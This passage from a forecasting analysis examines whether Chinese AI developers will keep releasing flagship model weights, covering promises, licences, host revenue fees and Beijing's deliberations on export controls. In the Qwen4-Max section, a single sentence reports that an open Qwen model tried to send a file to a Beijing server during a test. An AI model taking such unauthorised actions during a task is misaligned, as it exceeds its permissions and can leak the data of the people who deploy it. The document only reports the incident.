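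Similarly, Baidu opened the weights of Ernie 4.5 but never those of its reasoning model, X1. Other developers offered flagship reasoning models, including Moonshot's Kimi K1.5, Tencent's Hunyuan T1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, as a service without any known promise to release the weights.

Developers have been much better at keeping promises that included a date. Moonshot met its deadlines for K3 and K3.1 Pro to within a day, and Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights in the week it had named. Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3 in two weeks, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), and did so, though perhaps not on the exact day. Of the promises that failed, Alibaba's had no date and Baidu's was for "within a few months". There are only four dated promises, all from 2026, when openness was more common anyway. Still, this is a reason to be a little less confident about GLM-5.4 than about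 the models before it.

### Why a missing R2 means little

DeepSeek never released a model called R2, which might have seemed worrying in early 2025 because R1 had made the company famous. It moved reasoning into its V series instead. V3.1, released in August 2025, combined a reasoning mode and a faster mode. V3.2's technical report, which Willison quotes, describes training that combined reasoning with agent tasks and human preferences. The reasoning-only variant, V3.2-Speciale, was also open. V4-Pro-0813 lets users choose between three levels of reasoning.

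Someone who thought in early 2025 that DeepSeek had a 10% chance of closing should therefore have barely reacted to the missing R2. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing no open R2 if DeepSeek was closing, and a 90% chance if it was staying open but merging its product lines. Then

$$P(\text{closing} \mid \text{no R2}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 10.5\%$$

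It would be far more worrying if DeepSeek published the weights of a fast model and sold the reasoning version only through its API. Baidu did roughly that with Ernie 4.5 and X1.

### What the technical reports disclose

DeepSeek's R1 paper explained the model's post-training, which follows the initial training on a huge body of text, in enough detail for others to imitate it. It gave the reinforcement learning algorithm, the rules for rewarding answers and the order of the training stages. It also reported that one stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, but DeepSeek didn't release them. DeepSeek reported the training compute in other documents. The paper on V3, the underlying model, gave 2.788 million GPU-hours, and a version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 put the cost of the additional R1 training at $294,000.

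The 2026 flagships vary more:

- **Kimi K3** came with a full technical report. The published configuration is detailed enough that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) could count 93 layers and find that 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. On compute, the figure that Moonshot publicised was relative: Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* gives a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous generation. That doesn't tell an outsider how many GPU-hours K3 took.
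- **Kimi K3.1 Pro** has a launch post in which Moonshot AI describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and "substantially larger" post-training compute. This is much less useful to a rival than the R1 paper was.
- **GLM-5.3** has no paper of its own. Its model card attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, yet the technical report it cites is the GLM-5 paper from February, which can't describe that work. Z.ai's launch post fills part of the gap. By SemiAnalysis' account, it names several training techniques and reports that reinforcement learning ran more than 2.3 times as fast.
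- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813** had very little documentation at first. By Willison's account, the benchmark scores had apparently gone from DeepSeek's WeChat group to a Reddit post, which moderators deleted, and then to a table on Hacker News.

Three of these four releases are updates, whereas R1 was a new kind of model, so the list doesn't show that disclosure has collapsed since R1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 had no new paper either. The developers still write reports for new generations, as Z.ai did for GLM-5 and Moonshot did for K3, but they now release many more updates between generations, so a smaller share of flagships has a report. The vagueness about compute may be a real change, though two Moonshot models aren't enough to establish it.

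Even a real decline in technical reports would be ambiguous, because disclosing less could be an alternative to withholding weights. A developer that wants to protect its methods can stop describing them and keep publishing weights, which still bring in users and outside hosts.

### True and false alarms

A warning sign counts as a true alarm here if the developer then withheld the weights of the flagship in question for more than 90 days. If the sign wasn't about a particular model's weights, the same test applies to the developer's next flagship. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

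| Warning sign | True alarms | False alarms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected flagship is late | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A developer promises weights but launches without them | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| A developer's release lag grows | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Several developers hold back weights at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reasoning model is missing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A flagship has no new technical report | 0 | 3 | 2 |

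Promised weights produced two true alarms: Alibaba's promise for QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max, counted as one alarm, and Baidu's for Ernie 4.5 and X1. The six false alarms were GLM-5.1, M2.7, K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. The true alarm for missing reasoning models was also Baidu's, because it kept X1 closed and then kept its next flagship closed too. The spring pause counts as a false alarm because Z.ai and MiniMax both opened their flagships within weeks, although Alibaba didn't.

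Developers promised to release weights later in eight cases and failed to do so in two, or 25%. They withheld the weights of 13 of all 49 flagships, or 27%, so flagships with a promised delay were withheld about as often as flagships overall. Saying nothing about weights has been a worse sign, since 11 of the 13 withheld flagships had no promise on record. But silence isn't conclusive, as DeepSeek launched V4-Pro-0813 without mentioning weights and published them within a day.

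## Flagship models offered only through an API

A flagship model offered only through an API is the most direct sign that a developer is withholding weights, but it is conclusive only for that model. Forecasters still have to judge whether the developer will withhold the weights of its next flagship and whether other companies will do the same.

As a rough guide, the seven developers have launched 50 flagships, including one more withheld model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-0902, and released the weights of 36 (72%). Of the 50, 43 followed an earlier flagship from the same company.

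| The company's previous flagship | Next flagship withheld | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Opened | 3 of 31 | 10% |

Developers were almost six times as likely to withhold a flagship's weights if their previous flagship was closed than if it was open. Most of that difference is between companies, since DeepSeek opened all its flagships and Baidu almost none. Within Alibaba, the pattern is reversed. It withheld two of the five flagships that followed a closed one and three of the four that followed an open one, and no other company closed a flagship after an open one. Nine cases are too few to show that Alibaba deliberately alternates, but they do show that its latest decision doesn't reliably predict its next.

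### How Alibaba closed its best models

Alibaba has long published smaller Qwen models while selling a "Max" version. In its September 2025 launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, Alibaba Cloud called that model the company's "largest and most capable" and offered it through an API and a chat site. Readers can check most of the later steps against Alibaba's own pages too.

| Launch | Top model | Weights | Evidence |
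|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Max | None | Alibaba's launch post offers only the API and chat |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | Same day | Qwen's release log |
| Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | None | The log has only two smaller Qwen3.6 models |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | None | The log has no Qwen3.7 model of any size |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 12 Aug | Release log and model card |
| Sep 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | None | Press reports of a hosted update |
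| Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | None so far | Summaries of Alibaba's launch post |

The evidence is weakest for the January 2026 dispute between Alibaba's engineers and managers. Cheung and Wang cite a report in the Chinese outlet The Paper, and add that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI article, mentions turnover in the Qwen team's leadership but names nobody. The two accounts may concern different people, and neither establishes that anyone left because of a disagreement over open weights.

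If the managers won the argument in January, Alibaba's releases did not reflect it until the next generation of models in April. Alibaba published Qwen3.5-397B seventeen days after The Paper's report, and by 2 March Qwen's log listed eight open Qwen3.5 models.

A similar disagreement at Moonshot had a different outcome. In May 2026, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reported that, according to Moonshot technicians, the research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. Two months later Moonshot published K3's weights. Internal disputes are probably normal at a company that gives away an expensive product, so news of one should change a forecast very little.

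Sources differ on when Alibaba's closure began. The Strategist treats Qwen3.7 as the step back from openness, while Webster starts with the top version of Qwen3.6. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max as closed, which fits Alibaba's log. It also says top-tier Qwen models had been closed since late 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the closure to the start of the Max line in January 2025. Both dates can be right, because for much of 2025 an open Qwen3 model was Alibaba's flagship or close to it.

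Alibaba seems to have closed these models to make money. Around the time it released Qwen3.7-Max, it also began charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool. Qwen3-Max had been barely better than its open counterpart, but Qwen3.7-Max was worth paying for because it had the highest score of any Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index.

In August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a consumer machine. It scored 52 on a later version of the index, on which Qwen3.7-Max scored 47. Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max two days earlier. If Qwen3.7-Max launched on or after 14 May, the Qwen3.8-Max weights came out within its 90-day window, and Qwen3.7-Max would not count as withheld under the model question's clause about newer models. The release table has no such clause, so it still lists Qwen3.7-Max as withheld.

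### What Alibaba reopened in August

Alibaba promised on 19 July to open Qwen3.8. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not yet shown weights or benchmark results to support its ranking. The weights followed in August, in the week that Alibaba (2026) had named at the formal launch.

According to Qwen's model card, the open version handles only text, and users can't turn off its step-by-step reasoning. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first and comes with built-in tools. The card also says that the open version handles about 262,000 tokens of text as supplied and that users can extend this to just over a million, so *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* is only partly right in reporting that it lacks the million-token context window.

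Qwen3.8-Max counts as open here because Alibaba published the full-size language model, though without the part that processes images. Under a strict reading of "complete weights", it would not count, the seven-developer share would fall from 72% to 70%, and Alibaba would never have opened a Max model in full. A forecast question about a model that accepts images should specify whether a text-only download is enough.

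### Why did Alibaba change course?

The timing doesn't distinguish between two of the three main explanations. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in Shanghai on 17 July, and Alibaba made its promise on 19 July.

The Strategist considers Xi's speech the likely reason, but there is little evidence for this apart from the timing. Alibaba sold an improved Qwen3.8-Max without releasing its weights within seven weeks of the speech and a closed Qwen4-Max within four months, which would be odd if the company had read the speech as an instruction. The Strategist also quotes the conference chair's statement that governments should "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters like intellectual property. Xi's speech may still have influenced when and how Alibaba announced a decision it had already made.

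Competition from Moonshot is a better-supported explanation. Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's K3 at 60 and Qwen3.8-Max at 58, so a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have had to compete with a slightly better model that anyone could download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. Alibaba's choices fit this explanation fairly well, since it withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max when that was the top Chinese model and released those of Qwen3.8-Max when K3 scored higher.

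Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beat K3.1 Pro near the top of coding benchmarks, which would again be a reason to keep it closed. But *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. If Alibaba opens its best model only when a rival's open model is better, these mixed results could have led it either to release Qwen4-Max's weights or to withhold them.

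The third explanation is that Alibaba had found a way to earn money from open weights. Webster notes that it now sought a share of outside hosts' revenue. This would explain how Alibaba could afford to reopen, but not why it did so that week. If the arrangement had worked well, Alibaba could have released Qwen4-Max on the same terms, though three months may have been too short to tell whether it was working.

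The most likely explanation combines the last two: K3 made a closed Qwen3.8-Max harder to sell, and the new terms meant Alibaba gave up less by releasing its weights. If so, Alibaba's openness depends on other companies' open models staying competitive. Alibaba would then also be more likely to keep its own flagships closed if Moonshot stopped releasing its weights.

### ByteDance, Baidu and Z.ai

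ByteDance has kept every Doubao flagship closed since before R1. It would almost certainly keep the next one closed whether or not other companies were about to withhold their weights, so another closed Doubao is no evidence of a wider shift in China. The Strategist describes ByteDance as balancing the two approaches, because it opens some models while keeping its flagship image and video generators closed. An open Doubao flagship would be news, since it would suggest that even a company with a huge audience of its own saw something to gain from releasing weights.

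Baidu and Z.ai both switched from closed to open flagship models after R1, but only Z.ai continued to release its flagships' weights. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, then launched X1.1 without weights less than three months later.

The companies' markets probably explain much of the difference. Z.ai wanted American customers, while Baidu could sell Ernie to the users and businesses it already had in China.

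However, Z.ai isn't committed to openness in principle, and it has had a public argument for closing some of its models for as long as it has been opening its flagships. Its co-founder Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs". According to The Strategist, which quotes the article, Tang linked this combination to safeguarding national security.

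### Closed variants beside open flagships

A company can publish a flagship model's weights and then sell a better version without releasing its weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen3.8-Max-0902, three weeks after it published the original weights. TechNode reported that Alibaba trained the update further for coding and office work, and that it gained 22 points on a front-end coding leaderboard to take first place. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* describes it as a new hosted snapshot, not a weights release.

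It counts as a separate flagship because it is a dated update. If it launched on the date in its name, its 90-day window ended on 1 December, and no release of its weights is on record. Including it changes the count of flagships that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released with open weights in the second half of 2026 from six of six to six of seven.

Downloaders probably lost little. But if a company released the weights of one model a year and withheld those of each later update, downloaders would fall further behind while its "latest open flagship" still looked recent. DeepSeek, by contrast, releases the weights of its flagship updates too.

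The other companies' records are less worrying. Z.ai's two API-only Turbo models were side products, and the count includes no closed text flagship from MiniMax. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, an upgrade it could have offered only through its API.

Tencent is harder to classify. It released the weights of a Hy4 preview in August. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story, then listed Hunyuan 4 among recent launches. If the finished model's weights are still unavailable in early February, Tencent will have withheld them after releasing the preview's.

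### How to judge a new case

Four questions help to show how much a new API-only model should change a forecast.

1. Is it the developer's best public model? If an equally good one is available to download, downloaders have lost little.
2. Has the developer promised the weights by a date? If so, wait for the date, since developers kept all four such promises in 2026. A promise to open smaller versions doesn't count.
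3. Did the developer open its previous best model? If it did, its policy may have changed. If it didn't, the new case mostly confirms what forecasters already knew.
4. Do rivals follow? One closed flagship usually reflects one company's business. Several within a few weeks, with no promised dates, would point to a shared shortage or a government order.

The first three questions concern a single company. Only the fourth says much about whether Chinese developers as a group are closing.

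Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, replaces Qwen3.8-Max in the list of December flagships. By Alibaba's own account, it is clearly the company's best public model. Alibaba also reported that the average cost of a task in an internal test of office work fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The new model's lead over rivals is less clear. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, counts first places on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published.

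Alibaba has not promised to release the weights of Qwen4-Max. In Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company said it would soon release smaller versions. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba began to do so within three weeks. That model has 35 billion parameters, about one seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max. Alibaba also released small open models and kept the flagship closed for Qwen3.6.

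Qwen4-Max looks like a return to Alibaba's usual practice after one exception. Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had ever released, and the company had already withheld that model's September update. Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and "earlier Qwen flagships" suggests a longer history of open releases than Alibaba had.

Revenue is a simpler explanation than safety for withholding the weights, since Alibaba aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, as Сизов reports. Safety is still a possible motive. Alibaba announced new precautions with the model, and in October the AI company Cohere had reported that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But Alibaba also said it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills, which should make the weights safer to publish.

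Rivals had not followed by 5 December. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max came out, and a week after that release Z.ai promised to publish GLM-5.4's weights but gave no date. TechNode reported on 4 December that MiniMax had launched a new flagship, M4, which is too recent to count as evidence either way.

DeepSeek gave forecasters more to think about. On 3 December it published a policy on when it would not open a model, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The Shanghai news site Guancha gives the details in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek would test each model it planned to open for cyberattack, chemical and biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, without the safeguards of its online service. The result would put the model in one of three levels:

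- **L1:** It scores below the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after routine evaluation.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the frontier. DeepSeek must first analyse how close it comes to set "red lines".
- **L3:** It matches or beats frontier models in one of the risk areas. DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless that analysis shows an adequate safety margin.

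DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same document. The file had disappeared from its website by 4 December, so the policy may not be final. DeepSeek also hasn't applied the policy to any model, so it doesn't count as withholding. Still, DeepSeek had opened every flagship since R1, and it had now written down the conditions under which it would stop. While DeepSeek remains behind the American frontier, L2, which requires only extra analysis, is likely to matter more than L3. The strictest rule would start to matter as the company caught up.

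For Qwen4-Max itself, the 90 days end on 14 February 2027, or on 9 February if the limited preview of 11 November was open to the public. Alibaba had previously launched five Max flagships with no promise of weights on record, and it opened none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to avoid treating "never so far" as "never", adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

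$$P(\text{weights published in time}) = \frac{0 + 1}{5 + 2} \approx 14\%$$

Alibaba's plan to open only the smaller versions is a reason to lower the estimate slightly, perhaps to 10%. A promise to release the weights by a specific date would justify a much higher estimate. If the weights don't appear, the seven-developer share will fall only from 72% to 71%, and the forecast for DeepSeek or Moonshot should hardly change.

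## Licences that limit who may use or host the weights

A developer can publish a flagship model's weights and still limit their use through a licence, a text file in the download that sets out who may use the model and for what. Developers write these licences, which are unrelated to state export licences. The model runs just as well for someone who ignores the terms, but the developer can sue violators or refuse to do business with them. That is a real threat to a large hosting company but hardly any threat to a private user.

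The MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 is a useful baseline because it permits almost everything. Anyone may use, copy, change, host or sell the model if they pass on the copyright notice and licence text. A hosting company owes DeepSeek nothing, however much it earns from R1. DeepSeek also said people could use R1's outputs to train other models. Apache 2.0, the other common standard licence, adds patent terms and a duty to mark changed files, but these make little difference to most users.

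### The terms on each model

The table gives the main limits.

| Model | Licence | Who needs the developer's permission | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Nobody | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | Same as K2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Hosts and "AI work assistants" above $50 million a year | – |
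| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (not a flagship) | Custom | All hosts and "AI work assistants" | Same as K2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Non-commercial | All commercial users | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Hosts above $10 billion a year, through a safety review | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B (not a flagship) | Custom | Companies with over 100 million monthly users | No use in the EU, UK or South Korea |
| Tencent Hy4 (preview) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Keep the notices |

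Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3. K2 used the MIT licence with one addition, the display rule for very large products. Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot dropped the name "modified MIT" for K3 and consistently called the model "open weight", not "open source".

The new clause in Moonshot AI's K3 licence covers "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that let customers control a model's inputs, settings or training data. Such a business needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally, or that get it through Moonshot or a certified partner, are exempt. The clause also doesn't cover companies that only pass requests on to another host, or that build K3 into a particular feature of their own product.

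K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3 and probably has much the same terms, though this is unconfirmed.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold but covers more kinds of business. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) puts the threshold at $50 million in revenue over 12 months and finds no geographic restrictions. The licence also applies to AI work assistants, which a related Qwen licence defines as standalone products mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. A startup with $60 million in revenue could therefore build a coding assistant on K3 without asking Moonshot, but would need Alibaba's permission to build it on Qwen3.8-Max.

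That related licence came with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released about two weeks after Qwen3.8-Max. It has no revenue threshold, so even a tiny host needs permission. But eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba released the 27B model under Apache 2.0, so forecasters can't assume that one licence covers the whole Qwen family.

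MiniMax (2026) set the strictest terms of any open flagship here. M2.7 is free for non-commercial use, but any commercial use requires written authorisation in advance. What counts as commercial isn't obvious. One user on Hugging Face asked whether he would need permission just to have M2.7 help him write a commercial application. A cautious company would probably ask MiniMax first or choose another model.

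The limits on GLM-5.3 affect very few companies. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article by Tencent's technology news outlet republished by 华尔街见闻, reports that a host needs to pass Z.ai's safety review only if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. It interprets this as a security measure aimed at the global cloud giants, not a way to raise money. That fits Z.ai's decision to delay the weights for safety testing, although a review would also let Z.ai turn down a host for other reasons.

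### What a hosting company would pay

The K3 licence doesn't set a price. It only requires hosts that cross the $20 million threshold to negotiate. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Those talks were at an early stage in August. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller cloud platforms. One partner, Chinasoft International, confirmed a deal in July without disclosing the terms.

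Alibaba also plans to charge large commercial users of Qwen3.8-Max a share of revenue, as Forkast reports, but its rate isn't public.

Suppose a hosting firm has $60 million in annual revenue, $10 million of it from K3. The firm needs an agreement because the $20 million threshold applies to its total revenue, not just its K3 revenue. Suppose also that computing costs take 60% of its K3 revenue and that Moonshot gets the full 30%.

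| | No fee | 30% fee |
|---|---|---|
| K3 revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Computing costs | $6 million | $6 million |
| Paid to Moonshot | $0 | $3 million |
| Left for staff, other costs and profit | $4 million | $1 million |

The fee takes three-quarters of what the firm had left after computing costs. To get back to $4 million on the same usage, it would have to raise its prices by 43%:

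$$\frac{6 + 4}{1 - 0.3} \approx 14.3 \text{ million dollars}$$

It would then be competing with hosts of DeepSeek's models, who pay no fee.

Very few hosts are small enough to avoid negotiating. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A Hugging Face user argued that no company below the threshold could afford the hardware for K3, and that similar prices across hosts showed a lack of competition. Another replied that the threshold applies to revenue, not profit, and that hosts have high costs too. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices, though it considered such similar prices unusual for an open-weight model.

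Terms are harder to settle with the largest clouds. They often sell AI models within larger, discounted contracts, so it's unclear how much of the payment is for K3. Moonshot also needs to verify how much usage each cloud has sold, while the cloud has to protect its customers' data.

### Do stricter licences lead to withheld weights?

Restrictive licences can be read as a step towards withholding weights. A company that starts charging hosts has decided that free distribution costs it money, and it may later decide that withholding the weights would earn more. BestHub describes a shift away from free commercial use, citing MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Only M2.7 is a good example of a tightened licence, because K2.5's display rule was already in K2's licence and Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus.

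The opposite interpretation is that fees from hosts make it affordable to keep publishing weights. Let *m* be the share of each sale that a developer keeps after computing costs when it serves the customer itself, and *s* the share it receives from outside hosts. Let *f* be the fraction of those hosts' sales that would move to the developer if it withheld the weights. Ignoring publicity and other indirect benefits, withholding earns more if

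$$f \times m > s$$

With a 40% margin and a 30% fee, withholding the weights would be more profitable only if the developer won more than 75% of the hosts' sales. With a 10% fee, the threshold would be 25%. Under an MIT licence there is no fee, so winning any of those sales would make withholding more profitable. The average fee would be below the headline rate, because the smallest hosts and companies that run the model internally pay nothing.

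For Moonshot, *f* was probably close to zero in July 2026, since the company was already turning away new subscribers. *f* would be higher for Alibaba, which has its own cloud, so the same fee gives Alibaba less reason to publish its weights.

The record so far includes four substantial tightenings:

| Tightened licence | What the developer did with its next flagship |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Undecided |
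| Kimi K3 | Published the weights of K3.1 Pro |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Withheld the weights of Qwen3.8-Max-0902 |
| GLM-5.3 | Undecided, weights of GLM-5.4 promised |

Developers withheld the next flagship after one of the two restrictively licensed flagships with a known successor, and after two of the 29 other open flagships with one. All three closures were Alibaba's, so the difference may mean less than it seems. The other two closures followed models under Apache 2.0, so Alibaba didn't need to tighten its licence before withholding a model. AI Central linked the spring 2026 closure to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and that target was a better clue than the licence.

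K3 is the better test because Moonshot had consistently published the weights of its flagship models and continued to do so after tightening the licence. It also seems to have planned more releases, since its partnership with the hosting company Together AI covers future open-weight models as well as K3, according to 华尔街见闻. A company that expected to stop releasing weights soon would have less reason to make such an arrangement, though the partnership doesn't oblige Moonshot to keep publishing.

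So a new host fee shouldn't raise the estimated chance of closure by much, and it may even lower it for a company short of computing power. That would change if the fees failed to bring in money. 华尔街见闻 regards 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, since hosts can switch once a cheaper or less restricted model catches up. If the big clouds refused to pay, Moonshot could relax its terms to win more users, or it could withhold its next model and try to serve customers itself. The outcome of its talks with the clouds would be more useful for forecasting than the licence terms.

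A ban on commercial use is more worrying than a fee. MiniMax let people download M2.7, but businesses needed its permission to use the model, much as they would for a closed one. MiniMax may have softened this policy since. By late August, 华尔街见闻 reported that commercial users above a certain revenue needed written permission, and did not mention smaller ones.

### Licences that became looser

Several developers have also relaxed their terms:

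- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence. Qwen3-235B came out under Apache 2.0 in April 2025.
- MiniMax used a custom licence for its MiniMax-01 models in early 2025, then Apache 2.0 for M1 in June.
- Tencent barred people in the EU, the UK and South Korea from using several of its 2025 Hunyuan models. It put the Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, without those exclusions.

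A looser licence doesn't reliably mean a developer will keep releasing weights, either. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max five months after adopting Apache 2.0 for its flagship, and Tencent has not yet decided whether the finished Hy4 will be open.

Developers also have a small regulatory reason to prefer standard licences. The EU's AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from two documentation duties. TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify, because the exemption excludes monetised models. The exemption matters less for the largest flagships, because it doesn't apply to models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Models trained with as much computing power as K3 may well fall into that class.

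### Which changes to record

Anyone monitoring these companies should save the licence on the day the weights appear and compare it with the one for the developer's previous flagship. Qwen directs users to the licence file released with each set of weights, so a new model's terms may differ from those of the model before it.

| Change | Record it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use requires permission | Yes | Most businesses can no longer rely on the model |
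| Hosts must pay or negotiate | Yes, with the threshold and rate | Affects prices and the developer's incentive to publish |
| The revenue threshold falls or disappears | Yes | Small hosts need permission too |
| The rules extend to coding tools or other products | Yes | Affects companies that don't host models for others |
| The developer excludes a country or region | Yes | Users there lose permission entirely |
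| Large hosts must pass a safety review | Yes | The developer can refuse a host |
| MIT replaces Apache 2.0, or the reverse | No | Almost the same users can do the same things |
| The licence gets a new name | No | Only the terms matter |
| Very large products must display the model's name | Usually not | Few companies qualify, and complying is cheap |

The number of flagships an ordinary host could offer without permission is also worth tracking. Of the 36 flagships that the seven developers opened, the $60 million firm in the example would need permission for M2.7, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and probably for K3.1 Pro. If the few unconfirmed licences contain no similar limits, the firm could offer 32 of all 50 flagships (64%) without permission, compared with the 72% whose weights anyone can download. These four models have all launched since March 2026.

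## Signs from the Chinese government

In May 2026, Chinese legal scholars were discussing controls on open weights. By October, Chinese ministries had put open weights on a draft export list, and a duty to register some exports took effect the day they published it. Chinese developers kept releasing weights after the duty began, including those of at least two flag models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Forecasters have to judge whether Beijing is adding routine paperwork or preparing to refuse some releases.

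### The May roundtable

In May, the intellectual property tribunal of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University:

| Technology | What Chen proposed |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
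| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one under strict control |

Schemes of this kind are known as tiered governance. Chen's proposal had no legal force, since it was an academic's suggestion at an event hosted by a court. Other scholars had already argued for tiers, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of an unofficial model AI law. Huang Li went further and called for a list of models that developers may not release openly, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion on vulnerabilities would have barred Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

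At the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University worried that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but also argued for open weights, describing them as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A Chinese ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no foreign company can cut it off.

That argument only requires weights to be available inside China, so a domestic-only tier would be enough. Some other benefits Cheung and Wang list depend on foreigners having the weights too. Developers around the world improve the models, which helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, and countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. Beijing would give up much of this if it kept the best weights at home. It might also fail to keep them there, since any file that thousands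 of Chinese companies could download would probably leak.

### The commerce ministry's meetings

In early July, Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on China's most advanced models with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the meetings, and the state planning agency also attended.

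Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. One source said officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI startups. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

By the test used for the earlier warning signs, the meetings were a false alarm for Alibaba and Z.ai, the two companies that had been publishing flagship weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in mid-June, when the meetings had probably begun. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. ByteDance's flagship models were already closed.

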